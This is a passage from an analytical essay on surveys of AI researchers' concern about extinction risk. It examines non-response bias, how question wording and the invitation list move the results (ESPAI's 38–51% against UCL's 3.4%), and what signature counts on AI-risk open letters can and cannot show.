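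The claim that a sizeable minority is concerned has no such sharp threshold. In the lowest of ESPAI's four results for 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. At a response ratio of 2 the true share would be 23%, and at 3 it would be 17%, still about one researcher in six. The claim that a substantial minority of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk is therefore much better supported than the claim that most see at least 5%.

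### Which ratios are plausible

On 6 January 2024, the day Grace posted a summary of the 2023 wave on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called lilly objected that the survey's response rate was too low to support many conclusions about the field. The commenter suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk had never opened the survey, and thought respondents probably earned less than non-respondents and were more often academics. The commenter also said that leading medical journals such as JAMA want response rates above 60%.

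Christiano replied that a threefold effect was implausible. He estimated the likely size of the bias from the traits the organisers had measured. Academics were about 1.5 times as likely to answer as industry researchers, and junior researchers about 1.5 times as likely as senior ones. He expected views on risk to have an effect of about that size at most, and thought the true figure behind 40% might be 30% or 50%, depending on the direction of the effect. He also invoked the piranha problem, the statistical argument that one outcome can't have many large and independent causes, because they would interfere with each other. If a person's opinion on AI risk could double their chance of answering a survey about AI progress, dozens of other opinions and circumstances presumably could too.

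His yardstick is reasonable, but it is not a measurement, because where people work and what they think about extinction are different kinds of trait. Views on extinction are closer to the subject of the survey. Still, the invitation did not mention risk, so concern could affect replies mostly through something more general, such as an interest in where AI is going, and that indirect route weakens the effect. As an invented example, suppose that half of concerned researchers and a quarter of unconcerned ones have a strong interest in the future of AI, and that this interest doubles the chance of answering. Concerned researchers then answer at 1.5 times the rate of people without the interest, and unconcerned researchers at 1.25 times that rate, so the response ratio is 1.5 ÷ 1.25, or only 1.2. Even if everybody with a strong interest answered and nobody else did, the ratio would be 2, because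 strong interest is only twice as common among the concerned.

People who are excited about AI are also interested in its future, and many of them are not concerned, which would bring the ratio closer to 1. Bias could also arise more directly if researchers remembered press coverage of the extinction results from earlier waves. Christiano pointed out that the direction of this bias isn't obvious. Some people might answer because they were worried, and others to correct what they saw as an alarmist result.

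The low response rate is weaker evidence of bias than lilly's comment implies. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) gathered 59 studies that had estimated their own non-response bias. According to a National Academies chapter on non-response, it found very little correlation between the non-response rate and the size of the bias. This fits the formula, in which the non-response rate is only one of two factors. According to *An empirical examination of the relationship between nonresponse rate and nonresponse bias*, the extent of the bias in current theory depends on how people's willingness to respond relates to what the survey measures. For example, a fishing survey that only keen anglers answer will be inaccurate even at a 60% response rate, while one with a 15% rate can be accurate if people skip it for reasons unrelated to fishing.

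Response rates are still useful. *response rates and responsive design* (2017), a blog post on survey methods, discusses a later reanalysis whose authors concluded that response rates are poor predictors of bias but "far from irrelevant". The post interprets this to mean that response rates give only partial information, though higher rates seem to limit how large the bias can get. The worst-case bounds show how response rates can limit bias without predicting it well. A low rate allows a large error but doesn't by itself cause one.

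A ratio between about 0.7 and 1.5 looks most likely, so if the survey finds 40%, the true share would be roughly 30% to 50%. A ratio of 2 would be surprising but not absurd. The 0.7 to 1.5 range is a judgement, and someone who thinks the survey's reputation attracts worried researchers could reasonably choose a higher one. Settling the question would require data on the non-respondents.

### Going back to the people who did not answer

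The most direct test is to draw a random sample of non-respondents and work hard to get answers from nearly all of them. The organisers can then use this group to represent everybody who did not answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that 25% of the followed-up researchers turned out to be concerned. The overall estimate would combine the two groups according to their size:

> 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 25% = 27%

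This would imply a response ratio of about 1.8. The sample wouldn't need to be huge, because with 400 followed-up researchers, chance would shift the 27% by about four points in either direction. Paying each of them $500 would cost $200,000, while paying 2,778 respondents $50 each in 2023 would have cost $139,000. Lilly suggested a related design, inviting only about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers from the start and paying them more. Christiano agreed that a smaller, better-paid sample could be a good way to measure the effect of non-response.

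People who ignored five emails may ignore the sixth, and if only some of the researchers contacted again answer, the follow-up has the same problem as the original survey. The table shows the lowest and highest true share of concerned researchers possible if 25% of those who answer the follow-up are concerned, ignoring sampling error.

| Followed-up researchers who answer | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
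| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 27% | 27% |
| 80% | 23% | 40% |
| 50% | 17% | 59% |
| 10% | 8% | 85% |

A follow-up with an 80% response rate is very informative, but one with a 10% response rate is hardly better than none. It is therefore better to make repeated efforts to reach 400 nonrespondents than to send 4,000 of them one more reminder.

Pressing people to respond may also make their answers worse, because someone who gives in to a sixth email might type the first number that comes to mind. Olson, Feng and Witt (2008), in *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?*, say that nobody knows whether people recruited with extraordinary effort give worse answers, though survey practitioners have wondered about this for at least four decades. A follow-up with only the extinction question would take one minute instead of the full survey's 16, which should reduce both refusals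 and careless answers.

One earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), tried to include skeptics. They sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They worried that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely or a confused idea would not take part, so their invitation asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they considered the exercise misguided. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, still refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

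Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and pressed them in personal emails. Three replied. The two highly cited authors' dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI averaged about 2025, against a median of 2050 for those on the list who had replied at first. The person from the philosophy conference gave dates later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected human-level AI to arrive later, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

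The test is even weaker evidence about concern, because it compared only the dates people gave, and a researcher can expect human-level AI early and think it will go well. The questionnaire also asked how likely an "existential catastrophe" was, so the comparison could have included the three people's answers to that question too. Those three were only 11% of the 28 people pressed to respond, compared with the 31% who answered the original survey, so they may have been the least reluctant of the group. Even if all 28 had answered, the margin of error on the share who were concerned would have been about 16 points either way.

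### Reweighting by known traits

A cheaper approach is to adjust for traits that the organisers know for both respondents and non-respondents. Each reply from an underrepresented group then counts for more in the result. Müller and Bostrom's figures show how much this can matter, because their four groups differed widely both in how many people replied and in what they thought.

| Group | People invited | Response rate | Mean chance given to an "extremely bad" outcome |
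| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 10% | 6% |

The more pessimistic a group was, the higher its response rate. Müller and Bostrom report an overall mean of 18%, but 115 of the 170 replies came from the two sets of conference attendees. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the mean to about 12%. They write in their abstract that experts see about a one in three chance that the development turns out bad or extremely bad. The same weighting lowers that to about one in four.

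Pessimism probably didn't cause most of this difference in replies. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those attendees knew who was writing to them, and most of the others probably did not. But the survey could still overstate concern, if knowing the organisers makes people more likely to reply and the people who know them are more worried.

ESPAI's organisers invited all the authors they could reach at six venues, so a gap like this between conference-goers and the rest should not arise. Among the traits they checked, workplace had little connection with views on extinction. Region had more, because respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median risk, but reweighting by region would raise the share of concerned respondents by only about one percentage point. Reweighting corrects only for differences between groups. If academics and industry researchers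 were equally concerned on average, but the worried ones in both groups replied more often, weighting by workplace would leave that bias unchanged.

### Comparisons the organisers could make with data they have

In a comment on *2022 ai expert survey results*, a member of the survey team wrote that they had no data on selection bias and that he couldn't think of a good way to measure it. Someone replied suggesting that they collect basic facts about non-respondents and check whether those facts correlated with people's answers. Grace and colleagues did this for the 2023 wave. At least two other comparisons could be made without collecting new answers.

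The first test would compare early replies with late ones. People who answer only after several reminders would not have responded if the organisers had stopped sooner, so they may resemble those who never answered. ESPAI should have plenty of both kinds of reply. In 2022 the response rate was 8–9% before the reminders and about 17% afterwards, so roughly half of the replies came late. If replies to the 2023 survey split in a similar way, a gap of more than about four points in the share of concerned respondents would be too large to attribute to chance. The organisers' published list of checks on participation bias does not include this comparison.

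A gap between early and late respondents would be a warning sign, but finding no gap would prove little. Late respondents did eventually answer, and in 2023 they did so within nine days of the main invitation. Some had probably just been travelling. People who deleted all five emails could be quite different.

The other comparison would use people whose views the organisers already know. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to everybody who had completed the 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019, to see how their answers had changed. The organisers could therefore compare the response rates of people who had been concerned in the earlier surveys and people who had not, which would measure a response ratio directly, using opinions instead of careers. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2019 one had 524, so the pool is under 900 people. If about a quarter of them returned, that would probably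 be enough to tell a ratio of 2 from 1, but not 1.2 from 1. However, everyone in the pool had answered at least one survey, and people who never answer any might behave differently.

### Paying people more and asking why they refused

Survey organisers can use payment to test for bias as well as reduce it, by offering different amounts to people chosen at random. Suppose they invite 1,000 researchers without payment, and 100 reply, of whom 44 are concerned. They offer another 1,000 researchers $50, and 150 reply, of whom 60 are concerned. If everybody who would reply for nothing would also reply for $50, the payment brought in 50 extra people, of whom 16 are concerned. These people are more like the non-respondents than the unpaid volunteers are. Only 32% of them are concerned, compared with 44% of the volunteers, which suggests that concern may be lower still among those whom $50 did not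 persuade.

The 2023 pilot had this design, with about 1,000 email addresses in each group. Grace and colleagues used it to decide whether to pay people, and they don't report how the two groups' opinions compared. The groups were also too small to compare opinions reliably. In the invented example, chance alone could move the four-point gap between the paid and unpaid groups by about twelve points in either direction. The organisers then offered payment to the unpaid group too, which would blur any comparison that included later replies.

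Evidence on larger payments is thin. When lilly proposed paying $100, Grace replied, without giving figures, that she had tried it the year before and it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. Lilly found a drop hard to believe but accepted that the extra money might not have helped much. A drop could easily be chance, and in at least one wave Grace was changing several parts of the invitation at the same time. AI Impacts' later FAQ still lists paying some respondents "much more than $50" and estimating the effect as something the team could do. If $100 didn't raise the response rate, a useful test would probably need several hundred dollars per person, which is affordable only for a small random sample.

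Asking people why they refused is easier, but it has produced very little evidence. Two of the 12 non-respondents who explained themselves in 2024 had refused partly on principle, and AI Impacts guessed from this that such refusals might make up about 10% of non-response. If everyone who refused on principle was unconcerned and everybody else resembled the respondents, a 40% result would fall only to about 37%. But even if the 12 were a random sample of non-respondents, two out of 12 would be compatible with a rate of such refusals anywhere from 2% to 48%, and at 48% the true share would be about 24%. People who click on a link to explain why they won't take a survey probably also differ from those who delete the email unread.

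## Why surveys of the same field report 3% and 40%

Most of the gap comes from a difference in the questions. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), who reported 3.4% from a 2024 survey of AI researchers, asked respondents to name their biggest worry. ESPAI, which reported 40%, asked for a probability. The two teams also wrote to different lists of people, which probably accounts for a smaller part of the gap. Even if concerned researchers were twice as likely as others to answer ESPAI's emails, the true share would be 25%, still more than seven times UCL's figure, so selective replies can't explain the gap.

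### How the UCL survey worked

O'Donovan and colleagues wanted the views of people active in AI research, broadly defined. They collected 43,325 articles that researchers posted to a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024 in the categories of artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics. They randomly selected 99,516 of the researchers who wrote these articles and sent each an invitation and two reminders. They offered no payment, and the survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

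| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Kept for the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote an answer to the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |
| Named existential risk | about 126 | 0.1% |

The UCL survey's 4% response rate and the 15% for AI Impacts' own survey, ESPAI, are both correct, but they count different things. The 4% covers only the surveys that the UCL team kept, while the 15% covers everyone who answered at least one question. AI Impacts compares the two rates and objects that the UCL team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. Counting everyone who finished, the rates were 5.3% for UCL and 14% for ESPAI. ESPAI's rate was probably higher in part because it paid respondents.

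The exclusions matter less than they seem to. O'Donovan and colleagues kept only completed surveys whose respondents had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which excluded 1,058 people. Even if those people had named existential risk three times as often as the included respondents, the overall share naming it would have been just under 5%.

AI Impacts also complained that the choice of whom to survey was not transparent. The UCL team's 2026 paper addresses much of this complaint by giving the categories and dates. But it doesn't report any attempt to measure non-response bias, and it acknowledges that some self-selection is likely.

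The UCL list was broader than ESPAI's, which covered authors at six leading venues in a single year. The UCL list also included scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Even so, 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and another 20% said "somewhat".

### How free text became 3.4%

The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Topic-modelling software didn't help sort the answers, so one researcher read a tenth of them and drafted 65 categories. The team refined these to 51 and coded every answer by hand, giving some two or three codes. The published shares add up to about 137%, so many people who named existential risk may also have named something else.

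Malicious use came top with 10.6%, and existential risk was sixteenth with 3.4%. The ranking depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. They put existential risk in a separate category from several neighbouring worries:

| Category | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and stays under human control) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
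| Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment (loss of human agency or meaning) | 1.0% |

One answer in the last category reads "Eventual disempowerment of humans as the agency, capability, and generality of AI systems increases". This is close to ESPAI's question, which covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The five shares add up to 12%, but one answer could carry several codes, so the proportion of people with at least one of these worries is between 4% and 12%.

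Merging existential risk with alignment and control could have put the combined category in fourth place. The team could also have merged malicious use with misuse, creating a category of up to 20%. Any way of grouping the answers favours some concerns over others. Ananya Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in her article for Responsible AI UK that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and that more people worried about control or alignment than about existential risk.

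Even 12% is far below 40%, so the coding explains only some of the gap.

### One person can give both answers honestly

A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about false news, because it is happening now and affects people she knows. She could answer both surveys truthfully and count as concerned in ESPAI but not in the UCL survey.

Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still worry about it most, because nothing else on the list would be as bad. So the 3.4% isn't even a reliable minimum for the share of researchers who give extinction at least a 10% chance.

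In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, the same 103 researchers were asked both kinds of question. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll. Asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, only 20.4% chose misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend), according to Playtech. Another 37.9% chose misuse by people, and 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power.

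If more than 40% of respondents gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance and only 20.4% named misalignment, then at least 19.6% gave catastrophe that chance without naming misalignment. Some of them may expect the catastrophe to come from misuse, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a similar overlap in a survey of 111 AI experts. In it, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that newspapers exaggerate it, but a headline writer could report either number alone.

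Researchers can also be both hopeful and worried about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bao and colleagues classified 2,352 AI scientists by their views of AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both as high. In the UCL survey itself, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. This 9% doesn't measure concern about extinction either, since someone who expects large benefits might think they outweigh a 10% risk of disaster.

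### The same people, asked in another format

The UCL survey directly tests how much the question format matters, because it covered some subjects in two formats. Besides the open question, respondents got a list of possible negative impacts and could tick as many as they liked. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% cybercrime.

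In the open question, 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy, the nearest category to data use. When the same people could tick boxes at the same sitting, the figures were about nine and sixteen times as high, respectively. A list reminds people of things they might not have thought of, and they can tick several boxes, whereas they have to choose a single answer to "What one thing most worries you?"

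No comparable pair of figures exists for existential risk, so these ratios can't convert the 3.4% into a probability estimate. They do show that two ways of asking can produce a tenfold difference even when opinions are the same.

The number of answer categories also affects the percentages. Both groups were picking a main danger, but Cybernews respondents chose misalignment about six times as often as UCL respondents named existential risk. Most Cybernews answers fell into three broad categories, while the UCL coders used 51, and a concern will get a larger share when there are fewer alternatives. The surveys were also two years apart and had different respondents, so the difference can't be attributed to format alone.

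Differences in question wording within ESPAI move the share of concerned researchers between 38% and 51%. Asking researchers for a probability rather than their main worry changes the result much more.

### What people count as a catastrophe

Some of the disagreement arises after the survey, when people repeat the result in fewer words. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view of researchers in ESPAI as about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The median in the 2024 wave was 10%, but for either extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and people might survive the latter.

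One limitation AI Impacts lists is that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. It says there is some evidence that the fraction is low, because several respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. If so, the share of researchers who see at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone is lower than ESPAI's 38–51%. We don't know how much lower, because ESPAI never asked about extinction alone.

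Looser definitions raise the estimates. In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the average estimates of 272 experts gave each of 24 AI risks a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance. The panel looks more worried than ESPAI's respondents, but its bar for a catastrophe was much lower, since a large financial loss could qualify. The team also warns that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line. Because the percentages are averages, they don't show what share of the experts was concerned.

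### The surveys side by side

The table lists surveys that people might quote as "what AI researchers think". The dates matter because the oldest results describe opinion in 2023 and 2024, and only the Cybernews poll describes it in 2026.

| Survey | When | Who received it | Replies (response rate where known) | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI | October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 (15%) | Probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 38% gave at least 10% |
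| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI-related preprints | 4,260 (4%) | Greatest worry, in their own words | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | Published 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, plus doctoral students, contacts and safety researchers | 111 (10%) | Are catastrophic risks generally overstated? | 43% agreed |
| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | Corresponding authors of AI papers | 2,352 (8%) | How high are AI's risks and benefits? | 40.9% saw both as high |
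| Pew Research Center | Published 2025 | People it classed as AI experts | 1,013 | How positive do they feel about AI, and who should govern it? | More optimistic than the public, but also in favour of more regulation |
| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | People who had written or contributed to AI papers, including preprints | 103 | Probability of a catastrophe caused by AI this century | More than 40% gave at least 10% |

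The Cybernews row needs the most caution. Playtech gives the poll's dates and describes the respondents (43.7% were in Europe, 26.2% in Asia and 21.4% in North America), but not how many people Cybernews invited or how it found them, so the poll could have any amount of selection bias. The poll's 40% is close to ESPAI's figure, but two samples with unknown errors can agree by chance.

Even surveys of almost the same population may not be comparable if their questions are worded differently. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from the top AI and machine-learning conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and compared the answers with those from the 2016 ESPAI. But they had reworded many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. An apparent trend across the 2016, 2019 and 2022 results may therefore reflect changes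 in wording.

Other surveys of the field don't measure concern about extinction, though writers may use them as if they did. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. A researcher could believe that and still fear what some later method will produce.

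Views on AGI affect what people name as their main worry. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Of those who disagreed, 1% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 10% about hype.

### What the guest list does

Field's survey shows how much results depend on the mix of people invited. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. He added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme he had taken part in. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry researchers averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57.

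The overall average was 3.13, close to neutral, because the sample included few safety researchers. If they had made up half of it, the average would have been about 2.5, and Field could have reported that experts reject the idea that the risks are overstated. The safety group's averages are also uncertain. Each is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people.

People who choose to attend an event about extinction are a much more heavily selected group. In March 2026 about 180 people came to a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by two researchers who think advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the 89 who filled in a questionnaire both before and after the talk. Their median answer beforehand was already in the 40–60% band. Only eight of the 89 were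 faculty or academic researchers, and 13 were retired.

That questionnaire included the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other pollsters had used exactly the same words, so comparing the results isolates the effect of who was invited to respond.

| Group | Year | Agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard undergraduates (273) | 2024 | about 40% |
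| American voters (1,001) | 2023 | 70% |
| Audience at the Harvard talk, before it began (89) | 2026 | 93% |

The first and last groups were both at Harvard, yet they were more than 50 points apart. A change of opinion between 2024 and 2026 could explain some of the gap, but it would have to be very large to explain all of it. People had probably decided whether to attend the public talk based on its title and what they already believed.

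Selection this strong can also hide relationships in the wider population. In Field's survey, the people least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. In the Harvard audience, familiarity with the arguments was not significantly associated with the estimates people gave before the talk. Unconcerned newcomers would have produced that association, but they mostly don't go to talks about human extinction.

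Leaders in AI safety and related fields gave lower estimates than the Harvard audience when surveyed in February 2026, before a summit on existential security. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with a range from 5% to 95%. These leaders were also a selected group, but they were selected by profession rather than by interest in one pessimistic book.

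The two medians, however, measure different things. The Harvard question was about AI, had no time limit and came with the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The summit question was about the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and didn't mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause. One leader put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought most of the danger was disempowerment. Another said most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

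Safety specialists also disagree with one another. An older poll was sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median estimate was 70% among staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 26% among respondents who named another employer. An organiser can therefore change the result for "AI safety experts" substantially by inviting a few more people from one institute, even if none of the questions are misleading.

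### Separating the question, the guest list and the replies

If 40% of researchers were really concerned, selective replies alone could produce the UCL survey's 3.4% only if concerned researchers were about one-nineteenth as likely to answer as everybody else. Christiano thought even a twofold difference would be surprising for ESPAI, and there is no obvious reason for a nineteenfold one here. The low response rate makes the 3.4% less precise, but it doesn't explain why the figure is so low.

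The difference between the invitation lists could matter more. ESPAI's organisers found about 21,800 authors in 2023, while the UCL team identified 165,226. If all of ESPAI's authors were on the UCL list, and 40% of them were concerned and nobody else was, about 5% of the UCL list would be concerned. So the lists alone could reconcile the two surveys if almost nobody outside the leading venues were concerned.

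That is hard to believe. ESPAI respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample, so concern doesn't seem to be confined to a few enthusiasts. The Cybernews poll, which also drew on preprint authors, found more than 40% concerned, though it was small and so is weak evidence. A broader list probably lowers the share somewhat, because it includes people who use AI as a tool and have less reason to think about where it is heading.

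The main explanation left is the question each survey asked. The ninefold and sixteenfold differences within the UCL survey came from the same people on the same day, so they can't be due to who was invited or who replied. These differences are large enough to account for most of the gap between 3.4% and 40%.

The wording can also affect who replies, which makes the causes harder to separate. ESPAI invited roughly 20,000 people in 2023, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many researchers did the same, ESPAI's figure is too high partly because of its questions. Surveys that leave out extinction might put off worried researchers in the same way, though no one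 seems to have checked.

Each team has defended its own question. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts replies that policy always rests on guesses about the future, and that researchers' guesses are better than unstated ones. Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different uses of the surveys. The UCL answers suit someone deciding which AI problems researchers would like addressed first, while the probabilities are needed to learn whether researchers think a disaster is likely enough to prepare for.

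A small experiment could measure the effect of the question by sending one invitation to a single list and randomly assigning the people who open the survey to either the UCL question or ESPAI's. The two groups would be similar in who was invited and who replied, so any large difference would come from the question. About fifty answers to each question would be enough to confirm a gap between 3% and 40%. Repeating the experiment on both the UCL and ESPAI lists would show how much the choice of list adds, though that would need several hundred replies from each.

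## What open letters and signature counts show

Survey organisers start from a list of people, and anyone who replies can reject the worrying answer. Open letters have neither feature. Their organisers publish the names of people who signed, and readers learn nothing about those who refused, were never invited or never heard of the letter. A signature count therefore doesn't show what share of researchers agree with the letter.

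The count still gives a minimum. If 1,000 AI researchers sincerely sign a statement, at least 1,000 agree with it, though the true number could be 1,001 or 100,000. The count is little help in estimating what share of the field agrees, because hardly anybody signs a warning they reject. In the odds formula, this makes the ratio of speaking rates close to infinite, so nearly all the signers agree with the warning whether 2% of the field does or 90%.

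A signature count gives a minimum number of people who share a concern, and how informative that minimum is depends on how many people could have signed. In March 2023, a letter calling for a pause in AI training launched with more than 1,100 names, according to Fortune (2023). In July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, on the day it appeared. The counts are almost the same, but anyone could sign the pause letter, while only company staff could sign the 2026 statement.

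### How each letter gathered names

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, organized the pause letter. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the text after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signers learned of it only when asked to sign.

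In *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), write that FLI personally approached top researchers and industry figures weeks before publishing its letter and received hundreds of signatures, so the early signatories were not a random sample. The share of those approached who signed would be more informative about the field than the total, which doesn't show how many declined.

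FLI's identity checks failed at first. The letter spread on social media before the press embargo ended, and FLI says that some people maliciously added false names. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Sam Altman, Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule appeared on the list, and quotes an FLI officer confirming that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake. Altman's name could lead readers to believe that OpenAI's chief executive wanted his own company to stop training its next model. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* adds the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, who said publicly that he did not support the letter.

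The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then tightened its process. On one of its open-letter pages, it describes email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It labels a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has publicly declared support.

The final number of signatories is unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives 31,810, while Struckman and Kupiec counted more than 50,000 signatures within two months of publication. The larger number may include submissions that FLI never verified, though this is a guess. Neither total is a count of AI researchers. If all 31,810 signatories were among the 165,226 AI-related authors that O'Donovan and colleagues identified, they would make up 19% of that group. The real overlap must be smaller, since FLI had counted more than 1,800 chief executives among the signatories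 by the end of March 2023.

The Center for AI Safety used a much shorter text, a single sentence stating that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, as pandemics and nuclear war are (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, along with philosophers, economists, physicists and others outside AI. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

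A person who helped with the launch said at the time that signers had to confirm their work email addresses, which probably kept out most impostors. The same person said that the organisers published only names above a certain bar, to give the statement more authority, so a doctoral student who fully agreed with it might never have appeared on the list. The number of people who agreed could have been far higher than the hundreds of names published, and a comparison with the pause letter's 31,810 signatures would show only that FLI had a lower bar.

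The share of people who signed the extinction statement can be calculated for one very small group, the winners of the 2018 Turing Award. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement and LeCun did not, so the share is two in three. Anyone could calculate the share for a longer list, such as the 100 most-cited AI authors, provided they fixed the list before looking at the signatures.

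The 2026 letter had a stricter rule about who could sign, but its text was less demanding. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do AI research themselves. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

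The launch-day list survives in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy by the GitHub user akrolsmir. It contains 867 named and 267 anonymous signers, and outsiders have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones. Anthropic staff made up 533 of the signers, OpenAI staff 330, Google staff 191 and Meta staff 62. The remaining 18 worked at companies such as Thinking Machines and Microsoft. Signing didn't require research experience, so the signers include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer as well as several chief scientists. The list therefore measures support among company staff, many of whom are not AI researchers.

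The number of signatures also depended on the day it was checked. The letter's site later showed 1,171 names, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported more than 1,200, and the programmer Simon Willison found 1,324.

### What share of Anthropic signed

The share of employees who signed the letter is easiest to calculate for Anthropic, because its headcount is public for one date before the letter and one after. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) gives roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports around 5,300, citing the company's stock-market filing, and a German investor page, *Anthropic Aktie*, dates that figure to 30 September 2026.

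The letter appeared on 28 July, about three quarters of the way between those dates. If Anthropic hired at a steady pace, it had about 4,600 employees that day:

> 533 ÷ 4,600 = 11.6%

About one employee in eight or nine had signed by launch, assuming the company added a steady number of people each month. If it instead grew by a steady percentage each month, it had about 4,400 employees in late July and the share is still 12%. Unless the company shrank at some point, the share was between 10%, based on the September headcount, and 23%, based on the December headcount.

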